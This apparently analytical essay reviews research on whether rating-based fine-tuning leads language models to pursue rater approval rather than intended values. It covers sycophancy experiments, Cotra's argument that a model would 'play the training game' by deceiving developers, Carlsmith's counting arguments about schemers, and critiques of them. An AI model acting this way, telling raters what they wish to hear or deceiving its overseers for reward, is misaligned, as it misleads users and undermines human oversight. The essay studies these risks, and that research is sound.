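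GPT-4's sensible answers are good evidence that some short pointer leads to roughly the right moral judgements. But OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 on human ratings, and a model with an excellent concept of what raters approve of would give much the same answers as a model with a concept of good. Yudkowsky's example of something easy to predict, a thumbs-up, is itself approval. So neither side's argument shows whether a network has separate concepts of good and approval or only one concept.

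### What text can and can't separate

To predict a lot of text well, a network needs more than a concept of roughly "people approve of it". It also has to represent that people can approve of something that is wrong. A memoir might describe a whole town cheering at a hanging, and then the writer's shame at having cheered too. A court report might describe a doctor whose patients adored him while he overprescribed for twenty years. Novels are full of flatterers and hypocrites whom readers are supposed to recognize as such. Many nineteenth-century newspapers defended slavery, and later histories condemn both slavery and the newspapers.

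However, each of these condemnations expresses someone's opinion. The network can predict the memoir by representing what the writer came to think, and the histories by representing what historians think, without representing a kind of goodness that isn't somebody's opinion. On this view, text shows differences between the crowd's approval and the narrator's, or between one century's and another's, but not between good and approval as such.

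Facts have effects that opinion doesn't control. Colds last about as long with antibiotics as without them, however many people believe that antibiotics cure colds. A network that represents the cause of colds can use it to predict clinical trial results, disappointed forum posts and pharmacists' advice, while a network that represents only opinions would have to learn each of these patterns separately. Some of what people mean by "good" is similar to facts in this way, since pain, hunger and recovery affect what people write whatever they think of them. But whether it is wrong to deceive a dying patient for her own comfort affects text mainly through what people say about it.

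The medical chatbot could correct the myth about colds without a concept of good that is independent of all opinion. It could rely on a concept of what a careful doctor would say, which is still someone's opinion but gives the right answer. A narrower concept, what this particular rater will like, earns higher marks. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment and the "Professor Smith" prompt both suggest that networks are good at distinguishing different people's views. A concept of good that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion matters when careful doctors are wrong too.

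### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

To learn what a mistaken rater really values, a network has to divide the rater's behaviour into wants and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle how to do this, even with a preference for simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation:

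p(R) = π

The argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One example is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Results of this kind usually no longer hold once simpler explanations are treated as more probable, but this one still does. The table applies the argument to the rater who gives top marks for recommending antibiotics.

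| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to recover | Sensibly, apart from errors such as the one about colds | Probably well above the minimum |
| To give exactly the marks they give | Perfectly | Close to the minimum |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Close to the minimum |
| To avoid giving the marks they give | By always picking the worst option | Close to the minimum |
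| Patients to stay ill | By working against their own goal, with the same errors | About the same as the first row |

Any explanation that reproduces the rater's behaviour contains enough information to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself. The explanations in the three middle rows consist of π plus a few lines of code. If K is description length and c is a small constant, then

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c for every explanation that fits

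K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c for the three middle rows

The last row adds a minus sign to both the goal and the planner in the first row, and the two signs cancel out. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine even whether the rater wants patients to recover or to stay ill. These results hold only if such operations are short in the programming language used.

Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons, though not a proof, to expect the sensible explanation to be longer than the minimum. The explanation has to record how strong each bias is in each situation, and it depends on choices that behaviour doesn't determine. They cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

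The goal in the second row of the table is to reproduce the rater's marks, mistakes included, which is very close to the approval concept. A learner with only the ratings and a preference for short descriptions would favour this goal over "what the rater is trying to achieve".

A language model has much more to learn from than the ratings. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity. Text is full of judgements that rest on these assumptions. For example, "He only wanted to help, but he got the dose wrong" separates what a person wanted from the mistake he made, and a network that predicts such sentences well has to represent how people make that distinction.

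Writing is also behaviour, so in principle the theorem applies to it too. No amount of text can prove that people who say they want to get better mean it. Anyone who relies on a language model's idea of what people want is assuming that most people describe their wants fairly honestly, and that the usual distinction between wants and mistakes is the right one. A network can learn that distinction even if these assumptions are false, because it clearly helps predict what people who talk in those terms will write. The sensible explanation could therefore be very long when specified from scratch but short for a network that has learned from text. The network would still have to select whose version of the distinction to use.

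### Probes that found Alice's opinion

Experiments on separate concepts have mostly used truth, which is easier to check than goodness. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. The probabilities p(yes) and p(no) should add up to one, and the probe should be confident, so training minimises

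[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this score can't distinguish knowledge from an arbitrary yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. For any such property, a probe gets a perfect score if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Which property a probe finds in practice therefore depends on its inductive biases.

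Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews to test what unsupervised probes find in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With unmodified prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. In another version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes classified these prompts by Alice's opinion instead of by the review itself.

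In a subtler test, the model had to identify the topic of a text without being told Alice's opinion on that question. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes trained with the method of Burns and colleagues predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

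Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these tests, so Chinchilla still represented the truth, but something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the probes trained without labels may not have found a concept of Alice's beliefs. With the film reviews, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. The "truth" about a review was also whether its writer liked the film, so this test contrasted Alice's opinion with the reviewer's.

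Alice's opinions were random, so correct labels could easily distinguish them from the truth. The medical rater's marks barely distinguish the rater's opinion from the truth, so training may use whichever is more prominent. That need not be the opinion, since the probes on the quirky models mostly tracked the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better unsupervised methods would solve the problem. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, with each set about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. The number of these rival sets matters when comparing how likely different motives are.

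### Agreeing with a user who is right and with one who is wrong

If a model had a single tendency to agree with people, it would represent agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken user in the same way. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this with sums and simple facts, using only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated a direction as the difference between the model's average internal activity with and without the behaviour.

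In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praising the user was nearly unrelated to both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent its agreement first, and only later whether the claim it agrees with is true.

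The researchers then steered the model along each direction. Steering towards agreement with mistaken users changed the rate of that behaviour by 17 percentage points on average across layers, while the other two behaviours changed by about 1 point at most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because before steering the model already agreed with every correct user and almost no mistaken ones. A general push towards agreeing would raise agreement with mistaken users but couldn't raise agreement with correct ones, and a general push against agreeing would lower agreement with correct users but could hardly lower agreement with mistaken ones.

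A harder set of questions about popular misconceptions largely avoids this problem, because the model endorsed the user's false claim in about half of its answers before steering. Steering towards agreement with mistaken users changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed agreement with correct users. Steering along the direction for agreement with correct users was less selective, at 2.9 times. The two behaviours were still separable, but less cleanly than in the simple tests.

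*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy largely different parts of a model's internal activity. Steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while the model still agreed with correct statements of difficult facts more than 70 per cent of the time. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both parts, so the researchers could not explain this selective effect by the direction avoiding the factual part.

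Some separations may not mean much. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a probe distinguished sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions almost perfectly in both models. It also distinguished non-sycophantic answers to the two kinds of question almost perfectly, so it may only have detected whether the question was about a fact or an opinion.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered only fine-tuned models, and their experiments show more about truth than about goodness. The experiments suggest that a model can distinguish "the user is right" from "I am agreeing with the user", the distinction the chatbot needs for the question about colds. A test of moral concepts would need cases in which the user approves of something wrong, and someone would have to decide what counted as wrong.

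### Which intended value?

Even a model with a clear concept of good would have several versions of it. A reply to Wentworth's essay distinguishes between what an ideal philosopher would understand by "human values" after very long reflection and what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. Nobody can provide reliable examples of the first. The second is easy to find in text, but the reply describes it as a mess of contradictions. It predicts that an AI pursuing this second version would produce lots of performative displays of virtue, which sounds much more like seeking approval than doing good.

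Yudkowsky would prefer an AI to value something like low impact or corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from the people in charge, over either version. He thinks such concepts are missing from the training data because people don't have those values. Someone replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". Both could be right, because a network can learn a concept from essays that discuss it while having few examples of anyone who acts on it. Such a concept might take little information to specify but rarely be active, which would make it hard for training to use.

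Developers also have more ordinary targets, and these can conflict. For example, a user with advanced cancer might ask the medical chatbot how long they have to live when the company has told it to refer such questions to a doctor.

| What the model pursues | Likely answer | When it would part from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to the company | Refers the user to their doctor | When the rater dislikes what the company asked for |
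| Helpfulness to the user | Asks how much they want to know, then gives an honest range | When the rater is wrong about what helps |
| A written constitution | Whatever the document implies | When the rater and the document disagree |
| The rater's approval | Something gentle and hopeful, if the rater likes that | Never |

Obedience is probably the hardest of these to separate from approval when the rater also gives the instructions, because people usually like getting what they asked for. Helpfulness depends more on facts, and there is fairly good evidence that models can keep facts apart from opinions. A constitution has the advantage of staying the same when the rater changes. If the model has learned the document by name, a very short description could also be enough to specify it. But the model would still have to interpret the document, and might replace "what the document means" with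 "what my raters think it means".

Researchers don't always say which target they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and instead rely heavily on "preferences". If the intended value is whatever people prefer, it differs from approval only where people's ratings fail to reflect their preferences. The rater who believes antibiotics treat colds sincerely prefers the wrong answer, so on that definition the chatbot would be doing what its developers intended by giving it.

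## How predictable rating errors outweigh a prior preference

Fine-tuning can teach a model to pursue approval even if the model starts with a strong preference for the intended value. A concept that predicts the rater's mistakes fits the ratings better, and its advantage grows with every label, while the prior stays the same size. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between Wentworth and Eli Tyre, starts from Yudkowsky's claim that people make regular errors when they rate, so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. How soon this overcomes a prior depends on how common and predictable the errors are.

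### The price of a mistake in bits

Suppose the rater of the medical chatbot marks each answer simply as good or bad, and 2 per cent of these labels are wrong. A model that relies on the intended value can't tell which labels will be wrong, so the best it can do is give the correct label a probability of 98 per cent every time. It then pays 0.03 bits of surprise for each correct label and 5.6 bits for each wrong one, which averages out at

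−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits per label

A model with a perfect approval concept predicts every label, including the wrong ones, with no loss. If the prior favours the intended value by 100 bits, that advantage is gone after about 700 labels, of which about 14 are wrong. If only 0.1 per cent of labels are wrong, the average loss for a model that predicts from the intended value falls to 0.011 bits per label, and the advantage lasts for about 8,800 labels. Only nine of those are wrong, but rarer errors are more surprising, at about 10 bits each.

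A 100-bit advantage is a generous assumption, since Carlsmith's rough upper bound for pointing to a concept was 50 bits. It is still small compared with the amount of data that developers use. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. If each prompt had one label, eight predictable mistakes would be enough to cancel the 100-bit advantage.

Random errors don't outweigh the prior preference. If the rater sometimes clicks the wrong button at random, the approval concept can't predict when, so both concepts incur the same penalty of 0.14 bits per label and the prior still determines which is favored. If half of the mistakes are predictable and half are random, it takes about 1,650 labels to offset the 100-bit prior preference.

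This calculation approximates training as Bayesian updating, but gradient descent responds to the same pattern. In a simple classifier, each label changes a concept's weight in proportion to the concept's activity and to the gap between the label and the prediction. If a concept is active only when the rater's opinion differs from the truth, and the wrong labels all fall in those cases, they all change the weight in the same direction. If the errors are random instead, a few large changes from wrong labels cancel many small ones from correct labels.

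### Noise that hides the rater

Wentworth's hope in *Alignment By Default* depends on noise of this kind. The ratings must be good enough to point the model to human values, but too noisy for the model to learn how people produced them. The model would then use its concept of human values, which developers meant the ratings to represent, as a proxy for the rating process.

The table shows how such a window could arise when randomly flipped labels are added to the 2 per cent of predictable mistakes. It assumes that good and bad labels are equally common, and that it takes 100 bits to point to the intended value and 200 to point to approval.

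| Labels flipped at random | Labels before the intended value beats guessing | Labels before approval overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 120 | About 700 |
| 25 per cent | About 580 | About 6,500 |
| 40 per cent | About 3,700 | About 44,000 |

With these invented numbers, the window exists and noise widens it. Developers would still have to stop inside it without knowing where it ends. Some ordinary improvements to the data would also close it sooner. For example, taking the majority verdict of three raters would cut random errors from 25 to 16 per cent but leave any misconception that all three share.

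Wentworth himself says the window may not exist. He expects most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would reveal how they differ from human values. Developers might find a better objective by trying several and keeping the systems that seem to work, but this favours systems that look good to the developers, so the original problem recurs when they choose between systems. He estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, assuming the model had a simple representation of human values. Without that assumption, his estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

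Learning theory puts numbers on the hopeful half of the argument, the point in one reply to the essay that a model needs fewer labels when its existing knowledge makes the right rule short to describe. A standard bound for error-free labels says that a learner needs at most

(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε labels

where K is the rule's description length in bits, ε the error rate the learner will accept and δ the chance of doing worse. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, a 100-bit rule needs about 7,200 labels and a million-bit rule about 69 million. So a good world model can make values learnable from a realistic number of ratings. But the bound is about predicting labels. If the rater's mistakes are part of the pattern, the rule that predicts the labels best is approval, and pretraining makes that rule short as well.

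### Why plain honesty scores lower

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by comparing strategies instead of concepts. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she argues that Alex, her imagined scientist model, would get more reward by "playing the training game" than by being straightforwardly honest. Playing the training game means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the developers, and knowingly going against their intentions whenever that increases its reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding what it knew about the solar system. Cotra would be surprised if today's developers had no similar blind spots.

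Honesty could do as well in training as playing the training game only if Alex never met a situation there where it could tell that dishonesty would earn more reward. Cotra thinks Alex would probably learn to play the training game even then, though she doesn't argue for this in the essay. Wentworth and Tyre discuss the same limiting case, in which raters know everything. Human happiness and high ratings would then fit the data equally well, and other factors such as simplicity would determine which one the AI pursued.

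Cotra thinks better raters don't remove the problem. The essay's *Appendices* consider a scheme in which Alex talks to young children while older children grade its honesty, then talks to the older children while still older ones grade it, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn always to be honest, in case someone better informed was checking. But Alex would know that the developers can't keep finding better-informed people, so it could behave as if the best available raters were always watching and exploit only the mistakes those raters make.

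Another hope is that the errors of very different raters would cancel out. Cotra accepts that this could help when Alex can't tell who is rating it. Some predictable errors would then become random. However, Alex could often guess from context what sort of person was rating it, and some weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, are nearly universal. More varied training could also give Alex more practice at finding ways to score well in unfamiliar situations.

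### Can inductive bias rescue honesty?

Cotra thinks it is risky to count on inductive bias when dishonesty reliably scores higher, and she answers three arguments for doing so. The first is that honesty is more natural than lying, since people find it tiring to keep up a lie. She replies that people do lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do. The second is that early lessons might last, as they do for adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra answers that a network could just as well pick up some other early habit that scored well, such as curiosity, and that a pretrained model is unlike an impressionable child because it may already have been trained on many papers about reward. The third is that gradient descent has often generalised better than theory predicted. She replies that "better" has meant scoring well on new tasks, while the worry is about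 cases where scoring well differs from doing what people want.

She also describes the kind of experiment that would change her mind:

1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Choose a form of reinforcement learning that should reward using it, for example by rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects, because gradient descent finds that more natural.
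4. Show that the prediction was right.

Researchers would have to succeed at this many times, in different domains. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a specific way in which gradient descent fails to reach the highest reward.

Experiments on shortcuts show that researchers can sometimes predict which lower-scoring solution a network will prefer. Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred an easy feature to a more reliable hard one, and Cruz and colleagues could partly predict a similar bias in GPT-2 from how easily it could extract each feature. But these models were small, and their bias was towards features that were easy to extract, which may not include honesty.

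### Ways the better-scoring motive could lose

Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so a model would probably manipulate people clumsily before it could do so well. Some people infer that developers could prevent skilled manipulation by punishing clumsy attempts severely enough. Every path to skilled manipulation would then pass through models that scored worse than one that never tried, so gradient descent would not follow any of those paths. One answer is that a model could become a better planner and a more persuasive writer through harmless work, and start deceiving people only once it was good at both.

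The argument also barely applies to the question about colds. Telling a rater what the rater already believes takes no skill, so it earns reward from the first attempt. Reward will reinforce this behavior if it happens even once in training, but a model that never tries it will not learn it.

Tyre suggests that an AI may learn "don't hurt the humans" early in training, before it has a clear model of the rating process, because the idea is easier to learn. That motive might then persist after the AI understands how the ratings work. The difficulty, Tyre says, is that an AI penalised for stabbing and for shooting has to generalise far enough to avoid every other way of hurting people, but not so far that it concludes that the rating is what matters. Wentworth thinks that a more general intelligence would depend less on simple early urges and more on explicit search for whatever its training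 rewarded.

In the comments on her essay, Cotra argued that in almost every complex task a model could do slightly better by not being fully forthright, so the pressure never stops. A commenter found this convincing, but cited evidence that a network that has reached good accuracy may not switch to a better rule, even a simpler one. The commenter added that work on grokking, in which a network generalises suddenly after long training, might be evidence against this. The calculation for the simple classifier supports Cotra's claim about the direction of the pressure, but it also shows that the pressure is weak. With 2 per cent of labels wrong, the average push per label is only about a fiftieth of the largest possible one, and developers may well stop training before it has much effect.

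The same commenter wondered whether a model would find it easier to learn each of the raters' errors directly or to derive them all by reasoning about reward. A rough calculation shows that this depends on how many separate misconceptions the raters have. Naming one topic among a million takes 20 bits, so the chatbot could keep the intended value and add the exception "say that antibiotics cure colds" using about 20 bits, whereas switching to approval would take 100. Four wrong labels about colds are enough to offset the bits used by the exception. With more than five such misconceptions, however, the exceptions would together take more bits than approval, which covers them all.

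A chatbot with exceptions would also behave differently after training from one that pursued approval. If a new rater believed that vitamin C cures flu, the chatbot with exceptions would still tell the truth, because it had learned no exception about flu, while the one that pursued approval would agree with the rater.

### How predictable real rating errors are

The case for approval is therefore strongest if raters make many different mistakes that follow a common pattern. Agreement with the user is the best-studied candidate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when ratings that favour agreement make a model more sycophantic. For a small amount of reinforcement learning, the rise in the probability of agreeing with a user's false claim is roughly

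p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

where p is the probability before training and β, as before, is the price of moving away from the starting model. A model that starts out undecided, with p at 0.5, moves about 25 times as far as one that agrees only 1 per cent of the time. What the pretrained model already tends to do therefore affects how much harm biased ratings can do.

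The reward gap depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. In log-odds, the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so a reward model that fits these ratings will give correction a higher reward on average.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for 30 to 40 per cent. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from a model increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

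They suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A rater may know that the user is wrong but still find the supportive answer kinder, or may share the user's misconception, like the rater who believes antibiotics work for colds. They conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

Raters' working conditions could add another kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these conditions can shift many raters' judgements in the same direction even if each works alone, so averaging over raters would not remove the error. The paper presents this as plausible and testable but does not measure it.

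Some of the errors that models make as raters are very simple. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models and chatbots acting as judges disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of cases. The chatbots preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

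Part of this may come from small imbalances in human ratings. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. The trained reward models disagreed with people about jargon in more than half of the test cases. A weak but consistent pattern may have been enough for them to learn a rule. "Prefers jargon" also takes very few bits to describe, so a model could learn to exploit it as a single exception, without any wider concept of approval.

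### Students that outperform their teachers

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels, test whether a learner copies its supervisor's mistakes. Often it copies only some of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is 60 per cent accurate can reach 75 per cent by learning from a teacher that is 70 per cent accurate. It proposes that the two models have different knowledge, so the student can combine the teacher's with its own.

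*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that whether a teacher's errors limit what the student learns depends on how the two models' internal representations overlap. This fits the calculation in bits, because an error that the student cannot represent well is effectively random to it, so the student has no pattern to copy.

Students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, according to *Trust Functions* (2026). In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute overfitting to large models' ability to fit almost anything, which makes them useful but also lets them fit their teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training the student for too long, which in effect means stopping inside Wentworth's window.

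A pretrained model may copy a human rater's mistakes more easily than a small network's. The belief that antibiotics cure colds appears all over the web, often with an explanation of why people hold it, so the model has probably already learned to predict it. A small network's quirks appear almost nowhere in the model's training text. Experiments that use weak models as teachers could therefore make learning from people look safer than it is.

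## Counting the motives that fit the training data

A pretrained model can predict the opinions of many kinds of people. The medical chatbot might pursue the approval of doctors, patients, the company's lawyers or people who argue on health forums, and on most questions each of these motives would lead to the same answer. If dozens of approval concepts fit the ratings and only one intended value does, training might seem likely to produce one of the dozens.

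That is a counting argument. In its general form, many motives of type A fit the training data and few of type B do, so a trained model probably has a motive of type A. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to that of creationists, who argue that life must have had a designer because almost none of the possible amino acid sequences make a working protein. Even if their count is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because natural selection doesn't draw proteins at random.

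### More goals and more probable goals

Carlsmith sets out a version of this argument about schemers. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It has to value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cares about the long term and doing well in training is a good way to get more of what it values later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well.

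The strict counting argument is that training will probably produce a model of a given kind because there are more models of that kind. This works if gradient descent is equally likely to pick each model, which Carlsmith doubts. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he had dinner.

The hazy counting argument is more modest. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways still matters, so Carlsmith wouldn't give the same weight to a model that plays along because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, since only one peculiar goal produces such a model. He calls the hazy version unprincipled but says it is the one that persuades him, and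 worries in a footnote that he finds it persuasive partly because he is around people who already take scheming seriously.

Training can select a rare kind of goal even when another kind vastly outnumbers it, but only if something in training favours the rare kind. Carlsmith imagines that, among goals that score well, there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the remaining goals, 100 steps' worth of selection would offset that ratio, and training a very large model might take more than a million steps. In this example, training could favour non-schemers because schemers have to do extra reasoning. For the medical chatbot, the labels that separate approval from the intended value are the rater's mistakes, and those favour approval.

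### Many opinions and one intended value

A commenter on *Alignment By Default* raised this problem for Wentworth's hope that a model would use its concept of human values to predict ratings. The commenter argued that a model that is extremely good at prediction would also have several concepts of what different groups would *say* about human values. If the ratings are based on what people say, these concepts will match the ratings much better than the concept of human values does, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them is the best match. Wentworth agreed, saying this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the idea of natural abstractions held up. He later confirmed that his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success basically came from this problem.

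This argument doesn't need every concept to be equally probable, only many chances for a close match. Suppose each of 64 groups has a 5 per cent chance of sharing enough of the rater's mistakes to fit the ratings better than the truth does. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one group fits better is

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96 per cent

Real groups agree on many things, so 64 of them provide fewer than 64 separate chances. As a remedy, the commenter also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, in case those are easier to find than the concept of values. However, researchers would have to find nearly all of them, because the ratings would favour any good match remaining.

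If the ratings don't yet favour any concept, the prior decides, and the count matters directly. Suppose the chatbot has a million concepts with labels of equal length, about 20 bits each. With 64 approval concepts and one value concept that all fit the ratings, the odds in favour of approval are

(64 × 2^−20) / 2^−20 = 64 to 1

Now suppose the label for the intended value is only 14 bits long, as it would be in an efficient code if the network used that concept 64 times as often as each of the others. The odds become

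(64 × 2^−20) / 2^−14 = 1 to 1

Six bits of extra simplicity fully offset the majority's advantage in numbers. In general, a motive offsets n equally simple rivals if it is log₂ n bits simpler than each of them, which is about 10 bits for a thousand rivals and about 20 for a million.

Ratings soon change which concepts are worth counting. Suppose only 4 of the 64 groups share the rater's belief about antibiotics, and the chatbot gives 98 per cent probability to whatever label a concept predicts. One label that rewards the antibiotics answer multiplies the weight of those four by 49 relative to the rest, so the odds against the intended value rise from 64:1 to 256:1 (4 × 49, plus the other 60). After a second such label, the odds are nearly 10,000:1, and the four groups hold more than 99 per cent of the weight on approval, so the other 60 no longer matter. Some of those 60 were harmless anyway,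 because a chatbot that wanted the approval of careful doctors would give the right answer about colds.

### Why networks don't overfit

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, because a function that only memorises can give any answers to new questions. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. The share of these that also get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on such problems do generalise.

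Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on held-out data. The networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds, so gradient descent reliably avoids many bad solutions nearby.

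Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But it also implies that dice will often balance on a corner if it is applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, and that everything has a 50 per cent probability if it is applied to "either it happens or it doesn't". Counting goals therefore requires a measure, a rule for how much probability each region of possible goals should get, and Belrose and Pope see no justified one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

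Belrose and Pope also consider a defence of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope reply that talk of goals only summarises patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system has an explicit objective, but with enough plans to choose from, it would probably pick an odd one that happens to fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Anyone who assumed the system's goal was to avoid lawsuits would therefore predict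 its behaviour badly.

Carlsmith answered that people sometimes do have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York. He also didn't see the parallel with overfitting as a problem. He thought that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn *should* have taken overfitting seriously, and that finding out it doesn't happen is little evidence about schemers, just as learning that Bob prefers golf to the cinema is little evidence about where he eats.

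I think the parallel does more damage than this allows.

It gives at least one clear case in which the enormous majority of functions that fit the training data had no effect on the result, because of a bias towards simple functions. That bias also applies to motives.

### Counting networks instead of functions

Critics of the essay replied that it should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. The experiments on very small networks with random weights suggest that simple functions correspond to more of those settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

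Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, describes counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. In terms of counting, the list "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus…" is much longer than the list that contains only "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next in memory can complete it. A calculation shows the equivalence. Of all programs N bits long, 2^(N−k) begin with a given k-bit label, a share of 2^−k. A concept with a 14-bit label therefore appears in 64 times as many programs as one with a 20-bit label, so counting programs equally gives the same odds as weighting concepts by simplicity.

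But if we weight the motives by simplicity, it isn't obvious why their number still matters. Zack Davis, who reviewed the essay, raised this question using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that the calculation should still include the number of options, multiplied by how probable each one is.

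Counting the motives can change the result, because one motive can be more likely than each of its rivals but less likely than all of them combined. If the label for the intended value is 3 bits shorter than the label for any of 64 approval concepts, the intended value is favoured by 8 to 1 over each concept, but the 64 together are favoured by 8 to 1 over it. However, counting all 64 shifts the comparison by only 6 bits, and nobody has measured the lengths of such labels in a real model nearly that accurately.

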